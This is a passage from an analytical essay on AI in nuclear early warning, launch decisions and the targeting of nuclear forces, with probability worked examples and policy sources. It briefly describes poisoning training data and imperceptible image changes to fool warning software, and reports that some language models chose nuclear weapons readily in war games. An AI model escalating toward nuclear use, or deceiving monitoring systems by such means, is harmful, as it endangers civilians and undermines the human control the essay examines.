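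An enemy may also try to deceive the software. Changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a model misclassify it, and someone with access to the training data could plant errors there. A state planning an attack would want its missiles to resemble the harmless tracks that the filter removes. Accounts differ on how Northrop's software handles such tracks. Sodders describes it as reducing the false events that operators see, while Stengel told C4ISRNET that it would mark a track as doubtful but still show it to the operator. Stengel's version would be harder for an attacker to exploit but would save operators less work.

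Other uses rely less on guesses about a future war. Agahi describes proposals for AI that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or that looks for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Technical faults have caused several false alarms, so a program that recognises such faults could prevent some future alarms. But Agahi cautions that judging whether a detected launch is a threat also requires knowledge of the political and military situation.

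### How much to believe an alarm

That wider situation enters the calculation through Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an attack after an alarm has sounded. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in a million, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values. The rule says that

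P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm).

The denominator, P(alarm), includes both real and false alarms:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.00001 × 0.999999 ≈ 0.000011.

The numerator is 0.99 × 0.000001, so the probability that an alarm is real is about 0.09. In 100 million such days, there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or 9 per cent, would be real. False alarms would outnumber real ones, even though the system is very accurate, because attacks are so rare.

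The table shows what happens when the inputs change. Detection stays at 99 per cent throughout.

| Illustrative situation | Chance of attack that day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Peacetime, with a better filter | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
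| Crisis, with a better filter | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Crisis that also confuses the sensors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

If AI cuts false alarms tenfold in peacetime, the chance that an alarm is real rises from about 9 per cent to about 50 per cent. Leaders would be right to take each alarm more seriously, but about half would still be false. The effect on the risk of war depends on how leaders react. Suppose that under the old system a leader would have launched on 1 false alarm in 100. If leaders' greater trust in the new system raises that to 1 in 10, mistaken launches will be as frequent as before. If the rise is smaller, they will be less frequent.

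The argument for AI is stronger in a crisis. An alarm is then already 99 per cent likely to be real, so a better filter can hardly increase leaders' trust in it, and having fewer false alarms is almost entirely a benefit. This assumes that the filter works as well in a crisis as it did in peacetime. If unfamiliar activity raises the false alarm rate to 1 day in 1,000, an alarm is real only half the time, but a leader who relies on the peacetime error rate would still be 99 per cent sure it was real.

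No one can measure these error rates directly. A false alarm on 1 day in 100,000 means one every 274 years on average. Ten years without a false alarm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 day in 1,200. Engineers can test the parts of a system much more often, but they can only estimate how the whole system would behave in a real crisis.

The estimated chance of an attack before any alarm is also a judgement, and fear can distort it. If the real chance is 1 in a million but a frightened leader puts it at 1 in 1,000, an alarm that justifies only 9 per cent confidence in an attack will seem almost conclusive. Petrov, by contrast, considered a fault in a new system more likely than an American attack with five missiles.

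### When two sensors make the same mistake

The main protection against a false alarm is confirmation by a second sensor of a different kind. Suppose that a satellite system and a radar system each give a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day with a probability of

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion.

Now suppose that the radar system repeats a tenth of the satellite system's errors. The probability becomes

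1/100,000 × 1/10 = 1 in a million,

which is 10,000 times as high. The meaning of a double alarm changes as well. With the peacetime chance of attack and 99 per cent detection by each system, a double alarm from independent systems would be right about 99.99 per cent of the time. With the shared errors, it would be right about half the time. A leader who wrongly believed that the systems were independent would feel almost certain on evidence little better than a coin toss.

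A single AI model that combines satellite and radar data could make the two sources of warning less independent. A flaw in its training would affect how it interprets both. It might also learn that radar returns usually follow a satellite detection, and so interpret a faint radar echo as a missile because the satellite has already reported one. The screen would then show two confirmations, although the second was partly based on the first. Combining two weak signals can reveal a missile that neither would reveal alone, but the model that combines them can't also serve as an independent check on them.

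In November 1979, an American warning system falsely reported an attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a computer that was on operational duty. A realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data one would expect from a real attack, so Lin concludes that an AI responsible for integrating that data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, and that only someone able to look beyond the data could have recognised the error. His conclusion would not hold if the AI took readings directly from the satellites and radars, because a tape loaded further along the chain would not have affected them. A useful safeguard would therefore be to send sensor data by a second route, bypassing both the main computers and the AI, to people who know how to read it.

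Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose calculating whether such safeguards are sufficient with event trees, a method used in regulating nuclear power stations. An analyst begins with a fault, such as an AI reporting missiles that do not exist, and estimates the chance that each safeguard will fail to stop it. They suggest a possible target of keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year.

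Invented numbers can illustrate the method. Suppose false threat data appears once in ten years, the backup systems miss it 1 time in 100, the operators miss it 1 time in 100, and the leader orders a launch on 1 in 100 of the false warnings that get through. The yearly risk is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10 million, which is exactly the limit. But if the operators rely on the same AI as the backup systems, they might miss half of the errors that the systems miss. The risk then rises to 1 in 200,000, fifty times the limit, even though both cases have a human in the loop. Saltini and Pan accept that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify, and that governments may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence. The exercise would still be useful if it revealed which safeguards depend on each other.

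People can fail to stop a false report even when they have more time than a missile alarm allows. Truthout's *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relaying a CNN report based on an unnamed source, describes an American military analyst who used AI in spring 2026 to work out what a Chinese ship was carrying. The resulting report wrongly identified the cargo as something that could help build a nuclear weapon, and US forces were preparing to board the ship before anyone found the mistake. The incident suggests that a human check can fail when the people responsible start from the AI's answer. It doesn't show how often missile alarms would be wrong, because it was an intelligence failure and did not involve early warning.

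### How much time AI can buy

Messmer argues that using AI in early warning could reduce the risk of war by giving leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. AI can recognise patterns faster than people and examine more data. If leaders learn of a possible attack sooner, they have longer to ask for confirmation. Fewer false alarms also mean fewer chances to make a fatal mistake.

AI could save only a little time at the start of the chain, however. Satellite data already reaches the ground in under a second. If other systems are about as fast as the Pentagon believes China's to be, even an instant alert would add at most about four minutes to the 20 or 30 available. That would still help a leader who might otherwise have only a few minutes to decide. AI might save more time by shortening commanders' assessment after the alert, but this is also when they are most likely to notice a false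 alarm.

Faster analysis may not give leaders more time. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that it would encourage faster decisions and speed up a conflict. The way software words and displays a warning could also encourage faster decisions. In a paper prepared for the workshop, the Federation's Jon Wolfsthal contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image, but the red one invites a much quicker response.

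AI that predicted a launch could provide hours of warning instead of minutes. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, the US military is increasingly using AI in systems meant to predict launches, an approach that officers call "left of launch". But states prepare and move missiles far more often than they fire them, so false predictions would greatly outnumber correct ones unless the software were extraordinarily accurate. A false prediction would also be harder to disprove than a false report of a launch, because radar can confirm that no missile is in the air but not whether a government intends to fire one.

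The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with other ways to gain time for a decision, including changes in nuclear doctrine, before adding it to early-warning systems. A government that plans to launch on warning must still decide before the predicted time of impact, even with better software. A government that is willing to wait, and whose forces can survive an attack, can let that time pass and see whether the alarm was false.

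## AI advice in decisions to use nuclear weapons

A leader may have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons when a warning arrives or a war is going badly. AI could affect that decision in three ways. It could launch weapons itself under conditions that people set in advance, recommend a course of action to a leader who makes the final choice, or help prepare the intelligence the leader relies on, perhaps without the leader knowing. Automatic launch gets most of the public attention. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers are so fixated on it that they neglect more realistic threats.

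### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to automatic launch with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which it deployed during the Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe how it worked in *Out of the Loop*. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the Soviet leadership. If there was no link, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

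*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) gives a more alarming account. Christopher Ford, who oversaw arms control at the US State Department in 2020, writes that Perimeter was apparently designed to launch the whole remaining arsenal once those conditions were met, and he believes Russia still has it in service. The two accounts differ on whether a person could stop the launch. Even in the milder one, the official in the bunker would have had little to go on except the sensor readings and the silence from Moscow.

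Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation, which could have made a mistaken war less likely. Leaders who are sure their forces will strike back even if they themselves die have less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. The system also waited for explosions on the ground, so a false satellite alarm like Petrov's could not have set it off. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued since 2019 that the United States needs a similar system because newer weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, leave less time to respond.

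### Threats that a leader cannot take back

A government could also use automatic launch to get its way in a war of aggression, a possibility that *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) takes seriously. Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed opponent are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. An automatic system would launch regardless of that risk unless someone programmed it to take retaliation into account. A leader who switches on a system that will fire if the enemy crosses a certain line gives up some of the ability to back down, which may make the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car, an image that goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling.

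Three survey experiments in the United Kingdom tested the idea. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that the UK is obliged to help defend. All respondents first read a version in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but does not explicitly threaten a nuclear attack. They then read a version in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such action. In one form of this threat, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public read one of the two forms, while Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

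After each version, respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said how much they would support crossing it. The survey also asked about the risk of a launch by mistake.

An explicit threat had a clear effect whether or not it was automated. In the first study, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The table shows the added effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat that left the decision to Putin.

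| Sample | Expected chance of nuclear use | Willingness to cross the line | Expected chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

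In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the later studies because a real system might well have an override. Without it, the public still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to resist was no longer statistically significant.

The results for MPs are harder to explain. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent if Putin kept the decision and 39.1 per cent if a computer had it. Suppose an MP would cross the line only if

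G > p × L,

where G is the value of defending Estonia, p is the chance of a nuclear attack and L is the loss it would cause. Raising p from 38.5 to 39.1 per cent increases the expected loss by less than 2 per cent, which can hardly account for a nine-point fall in support. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they faced a machine that nobody could bargain with. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make it easier to justify backing down to voters.

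The 2026 essay says the research found that automation made the threats more credible. That is true of the public samples but not of the MPs, who are closer to the people a government would have to frighten. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, an advantage the threat would probably lack in reality. A real government would struggle to prove this, or to prove that its leader had no secret way to turn the system off. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such doubts could weaken the threat.

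The research therefore suggests, only from the target's side, that automating a launch might tempt a government. It does not show that any government wants to do so. Ford expects nearly all leaders to refuse, although he would not rule it out for North Korea. If a government did try it, the danger would be severe even if nobody believed the threat. In the Estonian scenario, a false reading from a Russian sensor could lead to a nuclear launch before anyone could question the reading.

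### When approval becomes a formality

More likely, AI would recommend an action and a person would decide whether to approve it. The safety of this arrangement depends on whether the person would notice and reject bad advice, and automation bias makes that less likely.

Recent experiments with chatbots suggest this bias can be strong. According to Defense One (2026), a US defence news site, researchers at the Wharton business school found in January that people using language models spent less and less time checking the answers or applying their own judgement. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that chatbots gave users a false sense of confidence by flattering and agreeing with them. Defense One also reports a concern that such tools discourage experienced analysts from using the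 intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions, the kind of judgement Petrov's decision depended on in 1983.

These findings come from people using chatbots, so the problem may be smaller among officers who have trained on a specialised system and know its faults. But these officers might also trust the system more, because they have seen it work.

A leader's stated scepticism about AI is weak evidence of how that leader would behave in a crisis. Someone who distrusts AI in general may still accept a particular answer from it, especially if the answer is plausible and checking it takes effort. The British public seemed wary of automation in the Estonian scenario, where people thought an automated system more likely to fire by mistake, but they were judging an imaginary Russian machine and had time to think about what might go wrong.

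Conventional war gives some idea of how human approval can become a formality. Ford cites press reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that generated targets in Gaza. Some officers, under pressure to produce targets quickly, reportedly treated its output as if it were a human decision and acted as a "rubber stamp". He also cites reports that Maven, an American system for identifying targets, may let an operator approve up to 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which would cut the time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds. Ford says he cannot judge these reports from outside and that both systems may simply make people better at the job.

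Approving recommendations quickly can be reasonable. If a program is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, an operator who approves everything will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. But that operator will get very little practice at catching errors, and each correct recommendation makes the next check seem less necessary. A president would not form this habit, because nobody makes nuclear decisions often enough. The president would instead rely on the system's reputation from exercises and other kinds of work.

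An American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify AI's part in a mistake. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* cites UN investigators who counted 157 dead. It also cites a Bloomberg report that a Pentagon review found that outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on Maven contributed to the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, had earlier reported that humans were at fault, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The two accounts may be compatible, since relying too much on software is a human failure. But neither shows that people working without Maven would have avoided the strike.

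### The case for a presidential aid

Ford thinks critics of AI advice often compare it with the wrong alternative. A president would probably decide better with experienced advisers and hours or days to deliberate than with a machine. But a president who has just received warning of a nuclear attack would have only a few minutes. Ford has the impression, from the little that is public, that the president would have to choose from a limited menu of strikes that planners had prepared in advance. If the president wanted to spare some targets and add others, the staff would have little time to work out a new option.

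A well-designed aid could put together an option that fits the president's wishes and estimate its military effects and the number of civilians it would kill. Ford argues that this would leave more room for moral judgement than the present system does. A president who wants to avoid hitting a city can act on that wish only if there is an option that spares it.

Whether AI advice improves a president's decisions depends on how good the advice is and how well the president can check it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a president acting alone would make a bad choice 20 per cent of the time, and that the AI's advice is bad 10 per cent of the time. A president who always follows the advice would make half as many bad choices as one acting alone. But if the crisis is unlike anything in the AI's training and 30 per cent of its advice is bad, a president who always follows it would make more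 bad choices than one acting alone.

Now suppose that the president recognises half of the bad advice and decides alone in those cases. The rate of bad choices in the unfamiliar crisis would be

30% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 20%) = 18%,

which is slightly better than the 20 per cent without AI. This assumes that the president never rejects good advice. Ford's argument is therefore strongest for the parts of the advice that an adviser can check quickly, such as whether a listed target is near a city. It is weaker for an estimate of deaths that nobody has time to examine. A low estimate could also make a limited nuclear strike seem more acceptable than it should.

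In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants the Pentagon to use AI to predict how an enemy would react to an attack. In his example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance that China does nothing, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on the base in Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several, and humans would still choose the targets.

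Peters argues that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But it is hard to find out whether it can. Forecasters can check a 10 per cent chance of rain against thousands of past days, but there has never been a large war between the United States and a nuclear-armed China against which to check a model's predictions. If a model gives a 10 per cent chance of a particular reaction, that might be a reasonable guess, but a commander could mistake it for a measurement. Tests in war games can show only how a model behaves in simulated crises, and some language models have chosen nuclear weapons very readily in them.

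Ford is doubtful about this kind of prediction. He suspects that AI will do badly for the foreseeable future at deterrence and at controlling escalation, because they depend on the fears, ambitions and moral judgements of leaders on both sides. He trusts it more with work that is closer to calculation, and goes further here than most supporters of human control would. Once an all-out nuclear war had begun, he writes, there might be some logic in letting AI find and attack the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons by itself, since speed would then matter most. The weak point is that someone would first have to judge correctly that all-out war had begun, when communications might be failing and a limited attack could look like the start of a larger one.

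### The Chinese ship

Leaders can also receive AI's conclusions without knowing that AI produced them. Something similar happened before machine learning was in wide use, when the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. The resulting assessments were biased but looked like independent calculations, and they contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

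The best-known recent case is a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed it on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The false report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. By the time officials looked at it more closely, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air.

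An analyst at Special Operations Command produced the report. According to *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, The Indian Express' detailed summary of CNN's story, the analyst gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to write up the finding. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that this second step put the mistake into the standard format of an official intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting.

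The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A colleague might have been suspicious of a strange answer in a chat window, but in an official report the same answer looked like normal analysis, and readers had no obvious reason to ask how the analyst had reached it. Everyone who handled the report afterwards could have assumed that someone else had checked the evidence.

CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the error "almost started a war". Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the underlying intelligence responded to CNN, and there appears to be no official account. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Boarding the ship might have led to a serious confrontation, but war would have required several more decisions, and nuclear use many more.

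People also stopped the mistake in time. One source told CNN that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but there is no count of them and no comparison with the errors that analysts make without AI. In 1999, for example, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of bad map information that did not come from a chatbot.

This kind of use is spreading faster than the use of AI inside nuclear command. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a strategy to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff at all classification levels. Officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how the tools are used, and some said the tools had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly.

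In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp revisited their 2024 assessment of the opportunities and risks of AI in the nuclear chain of command. They judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as using AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had already used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran.

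The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. He was referring to the analysis of large amounts of data, so his statement and the previous account, from the same year, can both be right.

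### What the pledges cover

During the November 2024 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, call it a valuable first step and describe progress since 2024 as modest. Ford considers the agreement "low-hanging fruit" because leaders are unlikely to want to give a computer that power.

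France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made a broader promise in a 2022 UN working paper. Shanahan notes that the promise commits them to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, although it never mentions AI. The US State Department put similar language into a draft of its declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

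Schwartz and Horowitz counted four states with such commitments in May 2025: China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their list did not include Russia, the only state known to have had a system like Perimeter. UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23 also addresses the subject, but it does not bind governments. The Biden–Xi agreement is not binding either, and Biden has since left office. In 2025 Shanahan thought it was uncertain whether later administrations would follow through. The United States and China could renew the agreement at the APEC summit in November 2026.

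The Biden–Xi agreement clearly rules out a system that decides by itself to launch. If Russia made the same promise, the automated threat in the Estonian scenario would break it. Perimeter is a harder case, because an official in a bunker might count as human control. Su and colleagues find that states have no shared understanding of "human control" or "human in the loop", and that national positions remain unclear. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a government was keeping its word, because satellite photographs of a missile silo don't show who or what would order a launch.

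AI recommendations are compatible with the agreement, because a president who had two minutes and accepted the first option on the screen would still have made the decision. The US military sees no conflict between AI advice and human control. The previous head of Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate" decision-making while remaining subordinate to humans. But acceleration can leave less time for the human judgement that the agreement is supposed to protect.

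The agreement also does not cover intelligence work. The 2022 paper is broader, because the word "informing" could cover preparing intelligence for a nuclear decision. But it calls only for human control and involvement, and a human was involved at every stage of the report on the Chinese ship. An analyst chose the data, put the question to the chatbot and circulated the answer.

Shanahan proposes a more specific rule that would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would have given commanders a reason to question the ship report before they sent aircraft. Disclosure would be less useful once most reports carried the same label, unless the label also listed which conclusions a person had checked against the original evidence.

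## Finding and destroying nuclear forces with AI

A government can risk waiting out a doubtful warning only if it believes its weapons would survive a real attack. AI could weaken that belief by helping a rival prepare a disarming strike, which would destroy a state's nuclear forces before the state could fire them. No state has attempted such a strike against a nuclear-armed enemy. AI could add to the risk of war by making one possible, or just by convincing a government that one will soon be possible.

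### What a disarming strike requires

An attacker has to find each weapon, identify it as real, track it until the attack arrives, and hit it accurately enough to destroy it. This has to succeed against nearly every weapon at almost the same moment, because the victim can fire back with any that remain. The chance p of destroying a particular launcher is the chance of getting through all four steps:

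p = P(find) × P(identify) × P(track) × P(hit),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose AI raises the chance of finding a launcher from 50 to 99 per cent, while each of the other steps works 95 per cent of the time. The value of p rises from 0.43 to 0.85. That is a large improvement, but 15 launchers out of 100 would still survive. To bring p up to 0.99, every step would have to work about 99.75 per cent of the time.

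*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026, AI Frontiers) lists six requirements for a disarming first strike. The attacker must prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome the nuclear taboo, which is leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Preventing launch on warning, in which the defender fires before the incoming missiles land, depends mostly on speed. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, while Pimpale's longer version of the argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but expects AI to find software flaws that would delay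 or confuse it.

Nuclear forces would be easiest to attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. But that is also when governments have the least reason to start a nuclear war. By the time a crisis gave them a reason, many of the launchers and submarines would probably have left their bases.

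### Silos, mobile launchers and submarines

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) make the best-known case that technology is making nuclear forces easier to destroy. States have relied on hardening (putting missiles in reinforced silos), concealment, and redundancy (having many weapons of different kinds) to protect their arsenals. They argue that accurate missiles have weakened hardening, better sensors have weakened concealment, and cuts since the Cold War have reduced redundancy.

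The article's evidence is strongest for silos. According to the Belfer Center's summary of it, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attacker in 1985 would have needed about 25 warheads for a 90 per cent chance of destroying one silo, while two modern warheads would give a 99 per cent chance. If an attacker fired 400 modern warheads at 200 silos, the number of silos in the summary's example, two silos would survive on average.

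AI had little to do with this change. Satellites found the silos long ago, and the gains in accuracy came from better guidance and navigation. Lieber and Press (2016) recall in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that in their 2006 model, an American first strike could already destroy Russia's whole arsenal. Most of the danger to silos would therefore exist without AI.

AI could contribute more against mobile launchers, which rely on concealment. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and software can search their output much faster than people can. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites researchers who claim that a moderate-sized set of radar satellites could watch most likely deployment areas almost continuously. But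 watching an area is easier than picking out a launcher under a bridge. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Inside Science that the challenges include combining huge amounts of data very reliably and getting the result to the right people in time.

Two recent campaigns show that attackers can seriously damage strategic forces without nuclear weapons. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, cites Israel's Operation Rising Lion, which significantly reduced Iran's ability to launch ballistic missiles, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic bombers. Neither attacker needed to destroy every missile or bomber. Israel could accept some retaliation from Iranian missiles because none of them carried a nuclear warhead.

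Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and absorbs light. According to Pimpale, radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and satellites that send out pulses of light might detect even a stationary one, but only in clear weather and within about 200 metres of the surface. Both methods give only a brief sighting. An hour after losing sight of a submarine travelling at 10 kilometres an hour, the attacker would have to search about 300 square kilometres, and after twelve hours about 45,000. Pimpale therefore thinks that continuous tracking would need large numbers of underwater drones, and that AI would have to make them far more capable of operating alone. However, Lieber and Press write that during parts of the Cold War the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

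### The arithmetic of 100 launchers

If a state has N launchers and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability p, an average of N(1 − p) survive. The chance that none survives is pᴺ. For 100 launchers, the results are as follows.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
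| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher still faces a 63 per cent chance that at least one can fire back. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, similarly argues, without calculating the odds, that a large technological lead might make a first strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school of strategists who go further and hold that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect.

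Missile defence could make an imperfect first strike more tempting. Pimpale writes that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, and calls this grossly inadequate. If ten single-warhead missiles survived a strike and each faced four interceptors, the chance of stopping them all would be about 66 per cent, assuming independent attempts and no decoys. If 20 survived and each faced two, the chance would be about 1 per cent. A small defence would therefore do little against an intact arsenal but might matter a great deal after a first strike had destroyed most of it.

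The table assumes that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others'. This does not affect the average number of survivors, but it can greatly change the chance of destroying every launcher. Suppose the attacker's tracking system finds every launcher on 90 per cent of days and none on the rest. Each launcher still has a 90 per cent chance of destruction, but the chance of destroying all 100 is now 90 per cent instead of 0.003 per cent. The assumption understates the attacker's chance of complete success in this case, and also when many weapons share a location. Analysts believe that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), so destroying one storage site in peacetime could put many missiles out of action.

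In other cases, assuming independence understates the attacker's risk. At p = 0.99, it implies that the chance of more than five of the 100 launchers surviving is less than 1 in 1,000. But if the 1 per cent chance of failure comes from a shared flaw, such as a type of camouflage that always fools the software, there is a 1 in 100 chance that all 100 survive. The first explosions may also alert the remaining crews, which would lower p during the attack.

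Neither side knows p. The attacker can test its satellites and missiles separately but cannot rehearse the whole attack, and the defender has to guess at a capability that its rival keeps secret. Suppose the true value is 0.50, so that about 50 launchers would survive and the defender could safely wait for confirmation of an attack. If the defender believes the value is 0.99, it expects one launcher to survive and sees a 37 per cent chance that none will. It then has a strong reason to fire on warning, even though its rival cannot disarm it. Strategists in the RAND workshops were describing this kind of mistake when they said that AI could matter even if it worked poorly. An attacker can also overestimate p. If it attacks believing that p is 0.999 when it is really 0.90, about ten launchers would survive and could retaliate.

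### Could an AI lead make a first strike affordable?

Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been infeasible mainly because of their cost. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of countering a weapon with the cost of adding one. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If the interceptor's cost fell to $100,000 and the missile's did not change, the defender could afford to keep building. A country with a large lead in AI might achieve such savings by automating design, engineering and paperwork, and could then build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors on a huge scale. Pimpale considers only the United States and China capable of this, and estimates that it would take the leader two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead.

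In this example the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts that AI will cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, which would only make the two sides' costs equal. The roughly 100,000 space-based interceptors he has in mind would then cost $100 billion, rather than $10 billion at $100,000 each.

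Even a tenfold cut looks difficult on his own figures. In the accounts he cites from two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent, and production the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold cut, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

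Pimpale answers part of this objection by noting that suppliers' prices include research and testing, so AI would make parts cheaper too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. But he explains that the price is high because manufacturers make too few star trackers to spread the development cost. A programme that built 100,000 interceptors would spread that cost thinly even without AI, so AI would save less on each one. He also accepts that research will eventually go no faster than people can carry out experiments.

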